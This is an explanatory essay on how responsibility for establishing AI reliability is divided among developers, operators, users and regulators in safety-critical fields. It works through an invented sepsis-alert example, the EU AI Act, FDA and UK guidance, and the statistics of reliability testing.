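# Who has to establish that AI is reliable in medicine, aviation and infrastructure, and how

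## What has to be known about an AI system, and who can know it

Some hospitals, airlines and utilities now use, or plan to use, software that learned its behaviour from data. Such a system may warn that a patient is getting worse, pick out a runway in a camera image or forecast the load on a power grid. People can die when it is wrong, so somebody has to find out beforehand whether it is reliable enough for its use and be able to justify the answer. That duty is the epistemic burden. Reliability is how often the system does what it should under stated conditions of use, and assurance is the work of producing and reviewing the evidence that justifies confidence in the system.

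Several parties could be responsible for establishing that an AI system is reliable. The developer (the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act) builds the system or sells it under its own name. The operator (the Act's "deployer") is the organization that uses it, such as a hospital, airline or utility. The user is the clinician, pilot or control-room worker who supervises the system or acts on its output. A regulator decides whether the system may enter service. The patient or passenger bears the risk, usually without having chosen the system and often without knowing it exists.

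### One alert, three questions

Suppose a hospital buys an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that staff need to treat early. The software reads pulse, temperature and blood results from the electronic record and puts a warning on a nurse's screen when its estimate of the risk passes a threshold. Anyone who wants to know whether the alert is reliable is really asking three things:

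1. Does the system meet its specification?
2. Does it work in this setting?
3. Is this particular output right?

The specification might state that the alert flags at least 80% of adult inpatients who will develop sepsis within six hours, provided their records hold certain blood results. Adult inpatients with those results on record are the system's operational domain, the circumstances in which the developer claims it works. Only the developer has the model, the data behind it and the full list of failures seen in testing, so it is best placed to say whether the claim is true.

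The hospital can separately check whether the alert works on its own wards. It knows which patients it admits, how fast its laboratory returns results and whether anyone is free to answer an alarm at four in the morning. It can also run the alert silently on its own records and compare the warnings with what happened to the patients. Testing a system on the operator's own data and in its own workflow is called local validation.

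A system can meet its specification and still fail on a hospital ward. Even if it does well there all year, it can be wrong about a particular patient. Suppose it issues a warning for the patient in bed 12. The nurse might see that he has just walked back from physiotherapy, which would explain his fast pulse, or that he is confused and his skin is mottled, signs that he may be seriously ill. The record may contain none of this.

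The regulator can compare products and demand documents, but it rarely sees the products in use on the ward. Regulators also differ in when they get involved. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, notes that the Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in the development of an aircraft safety system, while the US road-safety regulator more often does so near the end.

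Knowledge is similarly scattered outside medicine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines online platforms, data protection and financial services, and concludes that nobody in the supply chain has all the relevant knowledge. Developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use the models, and customers may never hear of the failure modes. The paper gives three reasons why this knowledge is not shared. Companies keep it to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; a company may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when components from different companies interact, so they first appear in use. Better disclosure would address commercial secrecy, but companies cannot disclose risks that nobody has discovered.

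### What the percentages mean

The following invented figures show what the alert might do for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 go on to develop sepsis.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sounds | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten alarms are therefore false, even though the alert is right about 90% of the patients without sepsis. This happens because there are so many more patients without sepsis that the 10% wrongly flagged outnumber all the patients who have it. A single accuracy figure does not show these differences. The alert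 classifies 895 patients correctly, or 89.5%, while an alert that never sounded would score 95%.

If *p* is the share of patients who develop sepsis, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 7%. In an intensive care unit where 200 in 1,000 develop it, they give 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, or 67%. A nurse who moves between the two wards should therefore treat the same warning quite differently, but she cannot learn this from the developer's brochure unless it also states how common sepsis was among the test patients.

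Sensitivity and specificity may change when the data a model receives in use differ from the data on which the developer built or tested it. This difference is called distribution shift. If this hospital's laboratory returns blood results three hours later than the laboratories in the developer's test, sensitivity might fall to 60%, and the alert would miss 20 of the 50 septic patients instead of 10. Staff would see nothing different on the screen. Drift is a change over time in the incoming data or the system's performance, for example after a new laboratory machine arrives.

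### What machine learning changes

In conventional software, an engineer writes a requirement, a programmer turns it into code, and a reviewer can trace one to the other. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. No line of code contains the rule for recognising sepsis, so a reviewer generally has to test a sepsis alert to find out what it will do with an unusual patient. Reviewers therefore have to rely on testing for much of what inspection used to help them establish.

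It may also be impossible to know why a system produced an output. Mishra's Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, explains that a human mind can follow only a few variables, while a deep-learning model, which passes information through many layers of calculation, may track anything from hundreds to trillions. *Data over dialogue* (2025) points out that even the designers of such systems cannot understand how they reach their outputs.

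Opacity has other sources, and the remedy depends on the source. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) borrows the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale and nature of machine learning. A developer can end secrecy by publishing, and a hospital can train its staff, but neither step lets a person follow all of a very large model's computation.

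The reliability of an AI system has long been known to depend on the setting. Durán and Jongsma cite Watson for Oncology, a cancer-treatment adviser from the decade before their paper, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. That system is no longer in use, but the arithmetic above applies to any successor.

### Relying on people one cannot check

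A nurse cannot repeat the developer's tests, but it may still be rational for her to believe the results. In *Epistemic Dependence*, a philosophical paper about human experts, Hardwig (1985) argues that a person without evidence for a claim can rationally believe it if she has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if she could not understand the evidence on seeing it. Otherwise, Hardwig argues, most of what anyone in a complex society believes would be irrational, and a layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

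When B believes a claim because A, an expert, vouches for it, B's reasons concern A's competence and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of such appeals is therefore sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig grants that whether a good reason to trust A is itself evidence for what A says depends on what "evidence" means, but he argues that B's reasons would still depend on A's. Asking another expert to check A makes the chain longer and leaves B still dependent on an expert's reasons.

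His main example is an article reporting a physics measurement. It has 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the knower is the whole group. The developer, regulator and hospital that handle an AI system's alert are in much the same position. "We know that it is reliable" may be true of them together when none of them could truthfully say "I know".

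Hardwig also says that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These reasons matter more for laypeople than for fellow experts, who can test the argument directly. A company selling a sepsis alert has an obvious interest in the outcome, so a hospital has a legitimate reason to want someone else to test the alert.

Machine learning poses one problem for this account. The claim that the alert catches four septic patients in five can be traced back along the chain to the people who ran the test, but the claim that the patient in bed 12 is becoming septic may have no such source. A specialist on the telephone could give reasons for that judgement. If it comes from an opaque model, perhaps nobody in the chain has reasons for it, and the only support is the model's record in other cases.

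### Track record against reasons

Durán and Jongsma think a system's record can be enough to justify believing its results. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a clinician may trust a result because it came from a process that is right most of the time. In their example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, trust is supported by checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results are artefacts of the model, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and the judgement of experts. They argue that demanding transparency only moves the problem, because if a second program explains the first, somebody has to justify trust in the second, which may be just as opaque. They still think transparency can contribute to the case for reliability.

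The bioethicist Alex John London reaches a similar position from medical practice. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, sets out his argument and responds to it. London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. He argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. He calls it "a lethal prejudice" to choose a less accurate model because it is simpler, without assurance of some offsetting benefit.

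In reply, Hatherley and colleagues deny that accuracy translates directly into better health. A diagnosis helps a patient only through what clinicians do with it, and clinicians may ignore a system they cannot interpret. If nurses stop answering alarms after weeks in which seven in ten were false, as in the table, a sensitivity of 80% protects nobody. Hatherley and colleagues also doubt the value of add-on explanations, because a program that highlights the suspicious region of a breast scan gives a physician who disagrees little reason to change her mind. They defend models simple enough to follow from the start. How much accuracy such models give up is disputed. Mishra, who argues that explanations are not necessary, expects a real loss in tasks such as classifying images.

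*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a more awkward objection to the track-record view. Reliability can be measured at many levels, and whether the doctor or the machine is more reliable can depend on the level chosen, so deferring to the more reliable one may not settle a disagreement between them. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients had surgery yesterday, and that they account for 65 of the 135 alarms, of which only 5 are true. The other 900 patients account for 70 alarms, of which 35 are true. The same alert is then right 30% of the time overall, 8% of the time after surgery and 50% of the time otherwise, and all three figures are correct.

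This objection seems to limit the track-record view without defeating it. For deciding whether to buy and install the alert, a good record in the right setting is better evidence than any account of how it works. But at the bedside the nurse has to know which record applies to this patient, and it helps to know what information the alert used. The track-record view can partly accommodate this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving "defeasible" reasons, which further evidence can overturn, and yesterday's surgery is such evidence. But a user can overturn an output only if she has something to check it against. *Data over dialogue* locates the harm of opacity in the clinician's reduced ability to test outputs against her own knowledge. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, read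 the existing experiments as showing that on-screen explanations do not reliably restore that ability.

### Knowing, acting and paying

Even a fully justified belief in an output does not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never develop the infection. Both groups may trust the algorithm equally. In the invented table, treating every flagged patient means 95 unnecessary treatments to reach 40 people in time, and testing cannot show whether the benefit justifies the unnecessary treatment. The duty to act well therefore requires both knowledge and a judgement about values, and that judgement belongs to clinicians and patients.

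The duty to pay compensation is also separate. Mishra distinguishes three senses of accountability: responsibility, proper conduct, and redress or liability. Each can fall on a different person or organization. For example, a nurse may act properly on a false reassurance, a developer may have caused the fault, and the law may require the hospital to pay.

In practice these duties often fall to the person using the system. Professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* finds this principle ethically strained where clinicians cannot realistically question the output. Such guidance relies on human oversight, in which a person is expected to notice and correct the system's errors. Automation bias makes this harder because people tend to accept an automated output even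 when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the system does not flag. Kasneci and Kasneci describe the result as a shift of epistemic labour from people to systems without a matching transfer of accountability.

The National Academies committee observes that in medical imaging and diagnosis, software commonly advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient's safety. Many other safety-critical fields expect assurance that a system is safe before it is deployed, without relying on a human to catch its errors. The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used, rather than leave the question until after an accident.

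## Dividing the duty to know between developers, operators and users

The developer, the hospital and the nurse can each find out something about the sepsis alert that the others cannot. If they have not agreed beforehand who will check what, the developer and the hospital may each assume that the other has checked how slow blood tests affect the alert.

### Drawing up an allocation

One way to prevent this is to write an allocation, a list of the facts that somebody must know with a name against each. For every fact, the hospital and the developer write down who has access to it, who could act on it, and who has a duty under law or contract to find it out. Part of the list for the alert might look like this:

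| What must be known | Who has access | Who can act | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of septic patients flagged in the developer's tests | Developer | Developer, by retraining or withdrawing the model | Developer, under device law |
| Delay before blood results reach the record | Hospital | Hospital, by speeding up the laboratory or doing without the alert | Hospital, if the contract sets a maximum delay |
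| Whether a nurse is free to answer alarms at night | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital, as employer and care provider |
| Whether the patient in bed 12 looks ill | Nurse | Nurse and doctor | Nurse and doctor, under professional rules |
| Whether an update has changed the alarm threshold | Developer | Hospital, by testing the update before switching it on | Nobody, unless the contract requires notice |
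| Whether the alert has got worse since last year | Hospital has the outcomes, developer has the model | Both | Often unclear |

Problems arise in the rows where different names appear. Suppose the developer issues an update with a lower alarm threshold, which raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and lowers specificity from 90% to 80%. Among the 1,000 patients in the earlier table, the alert now catches 45 of the 50 septic patients instead of 40, but false alarms double from 95 to 190. The developer may sincerely consider this an improvement, but the ward, which had enough nurses for 135 alarms, now gets 235.

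A contract can give a hospital both the information it needs to check an AI update and a duty to check it. The developer might promise thirty days' notice of any update, stating the old and new thresholds, and the hospital might promise to run the new version on the last three months of records before accepting it.

The last row is harder because neither party can answer it alone. The hospital knows which patients turned out to have sepsis, but only the developer can look inside the model. They could agree that the hospital will send monthly counts of true alarms, false alarms and missed cases, without patient names, and that the developer will investigate if the counts worsen by a stated amount.

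An allocation can also go wrong by giving a duty to someone who cannot get the information needed to fulfill it. For example, a contract might require a hospital to confirm that training data it has never seen represent its patients. The parties cannot list risks that nobody has discovered yet, but they can agree on who must look for them and who must be told.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will fill in much of the last column for hospitals and utilities in Europe. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that product law requires an outside body to assess before sale. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in an annex to the Act. That list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and software that sorts emergency patients by urgency.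 Civil aircraft mostly stay under aviation law, so the articles below do not bind their developers directly.

Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system must satisfy, and the developer has to make sure that it does.

| Article | What the developer must do | In the case of the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test against measures chosen beforehand | Consider what happens when blood results arrive late or nurses silence alarms |
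| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible, and take account of the intended setting | Include patients like those in the hospitals that will buy it |
| 11, documentation | Prepare technical documents before sale and keep them current | Record how the team built and tested the model |
| 12, records | Build in automatic logging of events | Log each alarm so that others can trace it later |
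| 13, information for operators | Supply instructions that cover purpose, accuracy, known limits and oversight | State that the tests covered adult inpatients with certain blood results |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | Let a doctor dismiss an alarm and let the hospital switch the alert off |
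| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions | Print the sensitivity and specificity, and say how the developer measured them |

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". A developer cannot tell from the Act whether it may sell a sepsis alert that misses one septic patient in five. The developer has to argue that this miss rate is appropriate given the product's purpose and the state of the art, and someone else has to judge the argument.

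Article 26 covers the operator. A hospital must use the alert according to its instructions and assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the alert's intended purpose. It must also monitor the alert in use. If the hospital has reason to think that the alert is creating a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the alert and tell the developer and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

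The hospital relies on the developer's instructions to meet its own duty. Suppose the developer tested the alert with blood results that arrived within an hour, and this hospital's laboratory takes four. If the instructions include the one-hour figure, the hospital can see that its input data are unsuitable. Otherwise, it could follow every instruction and still miss septic patients.

The two sets of duties leave a gap. Article 10 requires the developer to consider the intended setting when it chooses data, but the developer cannot test the alert in every hospital that might buy it. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the alert once it is running, but does not expressly require it to measure the alert's sensitivity on its own patients before switching it on. A careful hospital would do so anyway, though another could reasonably read the article as not requiring this.

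The nurse has no duty of her own under these articles if she works for the hospital. Her obligations come from her job and her profession. Her employer must train and support her, and the developer must give her a product that she can override. A hospital takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. A hospital that retrains the alert on its own records might therefore take on those duties.

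Most of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the listed uses, such as a safety component in a power grid, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, medical device developers answer to existing device law.

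The rules for medical devices may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to the part of the Act that already covers aircraft, where Articles 9 to 15 would apply to developers only through later rules for the sector. Which systems count as high-risk is also in dispute. The Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying systems, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the trade body MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine fixed rules with AI. A sepsis alert could easily combine the two, using a fixed rule for very high fever and a learned score for everything else.

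### Software that leaves the checking to the clinician

In the United States, the developer's duties depend first on whether the software is a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, revised its guidance on the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

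1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, so advice addressed to patients does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review independently the basis of each recommendation, the intention being that she will not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

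The independent review condition moves the burden to the user. If software meets all four criteria, its developer does not have to show the FDA that the recommendations are sound. The law relies on the professional to examine the reasons and decide for herself. For example, a program might recommend a lower dose of an antibiotic and display the patient's kidney function next to the guideline it applied. A pharmacist can confirm the blood result, read the guideline and redo the calculation. She may well catch an error that the developer's tests would have missed, because she is checking the dose for this particular patient.

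The case is different when the recommendation comes from a model that weighs 200 items in the record. The FDA's guidance recommends that developers describe the inputs, the logic in plain language, and the data and studies used to validate the software. The pharmacist can learn from this description how often the model was right in a study, but she cannot work out why it recommends this dose for this patient. On Durán and Jongsma's view, a good track record may be reason enough to trust the result. But a developer who offers only that record seems to be asking her to rely primarily on the software, which the exemption's fourth criterion rules out.

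The criterion also concerns what the developer intends, so software does not automatically become a device because doctors on a busy ward accept its recommendations without reading them. The developer has to make review possible, but whether doctors have time for it depends on the hospital.

The FDA's 2022 guidance expected exempt software to offer a range of options instead of one specific answer. Under the January 2026 revision, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible, since adding bad options to a list helps nobody. But a list gives the clinician options to compare, and under the new policy the developer is the first to judge whether there is more than one appropriate option.

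The sepsis alert would probably still count as a device. The 2022 guidance classed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as regulated, partly because people making urgent decisions have little time to consider other information and are more prone to automation bias. But Glenn Cohen, a Harvard professor of health law, says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI.

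Britain has a comparable boundary for ambient voice tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has confirmed that some of these tools qualify as medical devices, but that products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not. The agency tells users of these non-device products to consider carefully what information and practices they need to deploy them safely.

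The clinician can check the draft more easily than the alert because she was in the room with the patient. If the draft says "no chest pain" and the patient complained of chest pain, she can correct it. She is less likely to catch the error if she reads twenty drafts at the end of the day. A hospital that buys the tool can decide whether she reads each draft before the next patient comes in, so it bears part of the burden even where device law does not apply.

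### The UK's plan for shared responsibility

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on a new set of rules. A call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. The MHRA (2026) published a summary of the 761 responses, which included 511 from individuals and 238 from organizations.

One question concerned the laws that determine who is liable when a healthcare AI tool is involved. Patients and members of the public were the most critical, with 75% saying that existing laws are unfit for AI. Half of health professionals agreed, and 36% chose the milder answer that the laws have gaps. Healthcare providers answered similarly (49% and 33%). Among industry respondents, 62% said the laws have gaps and 14% thought they were sufficient.

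The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not describe the British public or the medical profession. An opinion that the law is unfit is also weak evidence that a court could not deal fairly with a real case. But the figures do show that the groups expected to share responsibility have different views of the rules that already bind them. They also disagree about existing safety and performance standards, with 46% of patient and public respondents strongly disagreeing that the standards are sufficient, compared with 5% of industry respondents.

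In their written answers, respondents agreed that responsibility should be shared but disagreed about who should be liable. Some would hold the professional liable for the final decision, others the healthcare provider that deploys the system, and others the manufacturer. One public body proposed that manufacturers be responsible for transparent and usable design, providers for safe deployment and governance, and clinicians for clinical judgement. An academic researcher complained that vendors do not supply the information needed to assess risk and benefit meaningfully. If this is true, the public body's proposal would give hospitals a duty they cannot carry out.

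Some duties fail because people don't know how to carry them out. The Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the UK report suspected side effects of medicines, also takes reports about medical devices, including those that use AI. The MHRA found that some health professionals had limited awareness of this. A nurse who does not know that the scheme covers the sepsis alert will not use it to report a missed case, even if nurses have been given the duty to report.

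The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, covering device law and the wider management of AI in the health system. HTN describes a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and other bodies each have their own responsibilities. The recommendations on contracts, readiness and staged authorisation matter most to anyone deciding who should be responsible for what.

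Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. The Commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Such a contract could include a commitment like the thirty days' notice of an update in the example above. But when a large company contracts with a small hospital, the terms may simply be those the company was willing to accept.

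Readiness means that a hospital is able to do its part. The Commission wants health departments to produce a toolbox that providers can use to assess themselves and to set up risk controls and governance for particular products. Providers would share their methods in return for access to a collection of what others have tried. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists a separate recommendation that providers train their staff to use AI.

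Staged authorisation would allow a new model to be used before the evidence is complete. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the idea to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A model would first operate under close supervision and tight limits, then get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and performed well in practice. The first sites could be hospitals that have shown they are ready.

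Five hospitals might use the sepsis alert for six months while a doctor assesses every patient, whether or not the alarm sounds. This would reveal missed cases as well as false alarms. All later buyers would benefit from these hospitals' work, so somebody has to decide who pays the doctors. The first patients would also accept a risk that later patients avoid, which makes the quality of the supervision especially important.

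The Commission was also concerned about software in Class I, the lowest-risk class of device, which manufacturers can assign to their own products. It found that many AI products enter the market this way, that their risks and benefits are poorly understood as a result, and that some may need more oversight before use. It also recommended fining manufacturers that break the rules.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this does not immediately change the law. The government has promised a preliminary implementation plan by the end of 2026 and a full one by spring 2027, according to the news report *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos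 médicos baseados em IA* (2026). A British hospital that buys an AI alert this winter will therefore have to write its own allocation of the duty to know.

Mondaq expects the recommendations, if enacted, to increase the burden on providers and adopters, who would have to collect and respond to performance data. Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the Commission's research. She says in the MHRA's announcement that the real test is whether the health service has the capacity, skills and systems to do this at scale.

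### Where to put the main burden

#### On developers

Developers know most about the model, and a developer that finds a fault can correct it for every customer. General testing is also cheaper if one party does it. If a thorough test costs £100,000, a developer can pay for it once, while 150 hospitals that each repeated it would spend £15 million in total. Developers also profit from the sale, and a company that must prove its product reliable has less reason to sell a weak one and leave customers to discover its faults.

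The best objection is that a developer cannot know how its product will perform in a place where it has never been used. Cohen compares medical AI with aspirin and statins, which also affect people differently, but in ways doctors can largely describe in advance. With AI, he says, performance depends heavily on how a hospital implements it, and results may vary greatly between hospitals.

A developer could monitor every site remotely, but would probably need patient data to do so. Respondents to the UK call for evidence said that monitoring should not give manufacturers inappropriate access to confidential records. The developer can therefore do most of the general work of establishing reliability, but someone at each site has to do the local part.

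#### On operators

A hospital chooses the sepsis alert, decides which wards will use it, arranges the staffing and often sets the alarm threshold. It has the records that show who became septic, and it can switch the alert off immediately. No other party can both observe the alert in use and change the conditions it is used in. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance that, as the Harvard Gazette reports, leaves compliance largely to individual facilities.

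Cohen and his colleagues called this guidance a good start, but they want changes to ease the load on small hospital systems. Evaluation and monitoring can be expensive, and Cohen says only some hospitals can do them. A teaching hospital with a data team may discover within a month that the alert misses a fifth more cases than advertised, while a rural hospital using the same alert may never find out. The rural hospital's patients would then be less protected because of where they live.

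Hospitals could reduce this problem by pooling their work, and the Commission's shared collection of practices is a step toward that. A regional group might employ one team to test the alert on records from all its members. But the team would still have to check each hospital's results separately, because the alert could perform well on average and still perform poorly at a hospital with a slow laboratory.

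#### On users

Hardwig's chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, and for the patient in bed 12 that may be the nurse. She is also the last person who can stop a mistake before it reaches him. A clinician who is accountable for a decision also has a reason to check it carefully. Participants at a meeting on medical AI described by Harvard Medical School recommended that clinicians remain legally responsible for patient care. Patients and members of the public who answered the UK call for evidence expected a human clinician to check decisions that involve AI.

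This is a good argument for making users responsible for judgements about the patient, but a poor one for making them responsible for knowing how reliable the system is. Suppose the nurse looks after ten patients a year who develop sepsis. An alert with 80% sensitivity will catch eight of them on average, and one with 60% sensitivity will catch six. With so few patients, however, the worse alert will still catch eight or more by chance about one year in six. The nurse could use it for a year without realising that it misses, on average, twice as many septic patients as the better one. She may also never hear about a missed patient who became ill after moving to another ward.

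A public body told the UK inquiry that responsibility should be explicit and proportionate "rather than implicitly pushed onto frontline clinicians". The nurse's numbers show that this is a practical concern as well as one of fairness, because the duty would fall on someone with no means of carrying it out and the fault would remain undiscovered.

#### According to control

Many people therefore want whoever controls a decision to have the duty to know what is needed to make it well. An industry organization told the MHRA that responsibility should depend on who controls what across the life of an AI system. A health professional added that liability should also take account of reasonable reliance and of how adequate the safeguards were. On this approach, the developer is responsible for the model, the hospital for the laboratory delay and the nurse for her examination of the patient. If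 the hospital later takes over a task from the developer, it takes over the duty too. The AI Act partly takes this approach by limiting the hospital's duty over input data to the data the hospital controls.

The approach is weak where people control something they don't understand. For example, a developer might let each hospital set an alert's threshold anywhere from 1 to 100. If the alert then misses patients, the developer can point out that the hospital chose the setting, even though only the developer may have known that raising the threshold from 40 to 50 lowers sensitivity from 80% to 65%. Without a table of the sensitivity and false alarms to expect at each setting, the hospital has control in name only. A fair rule would therefore require anyone who gives others control to also give them the information they need to use it.

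Shared control also gives everyone a chance to blame someone else. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the trade association techUK, reports that its members told the MHRA that unclear liability creates a climate of fear among developers and operators. *Aligning vision and reality*, from England's Health Innovation Network, argues that poorly defined responsibility is a bigger risk than shared responsibility. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, similarly holds that managing the risks of AI is not any one organization's job, but welcomes clear lines of accountability.

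Clear definitions help only with facts that somebody has thought to list, so they do not help with a fault that arises between two products that each work as their makers intended. Suppose the supplier of the laboratory system starts reporting a blood result in different units. The laboratory system is correct, and the alert processes the numbers as designed, but its warnings are now wrong. Neither supplier controls the connection, and they may not know about each other. The hospital, or a contractor it hired, joined the two systems and is probably the only party that could have noticed the problem. An allocation by control has to name that party in advance and require it to test the connection whenever either system changes.

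## Working out how much testing is enough

Whoever must test a system must also decide when to stop testing. A sepsis alert that flags all 50 septic patients in a test may still miss the next one. Statistics can show how high the failure rate could still be after such a result, and therefore how many trials are needed to support a given claim.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance of no failure in a single trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

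(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the tester needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. The exact formula gives 299 trials for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

If one of the 299 cases fails, the tester can no longer make the claim. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 cases, and the tester has to choose it before testing starts. Even a system that errs once in 1,000 cases, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of failing the 299-case test.

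"95% confidence" means that a system with a 1% error rate would handle 299 test cases without an error only about one time in twenty. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before testing.

### One failure in a billion hours

The requirement for civil airliners is much stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. One copy of the system, running continuously, would need about 340,000 years.

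The limit itself is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that it leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies the fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in its whole working life, which would provide only a thirtieth of the evidence needed.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce a first failure. They call reliability "ultra" when the failure rate is below one in ten million per hour.

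They also examined a common shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But testing finds the common faults first, so the remaining ones are rare, and finding the 23rd would take more than 300,000 years.

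Systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second. A system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing to meet Butler and Finelli's target, if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. A developer could test a scan-reading model this way on stored images, but would need more than 400 million of them, each with a known right answer.

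Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a reliability requirement low enough to test or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers achieved ultra-high reliability, they would not know it until the product had been used extensively. Both papers show that feasible testing cannot establish that the systems are safe enough, but neither shows that the systems are unsafe.

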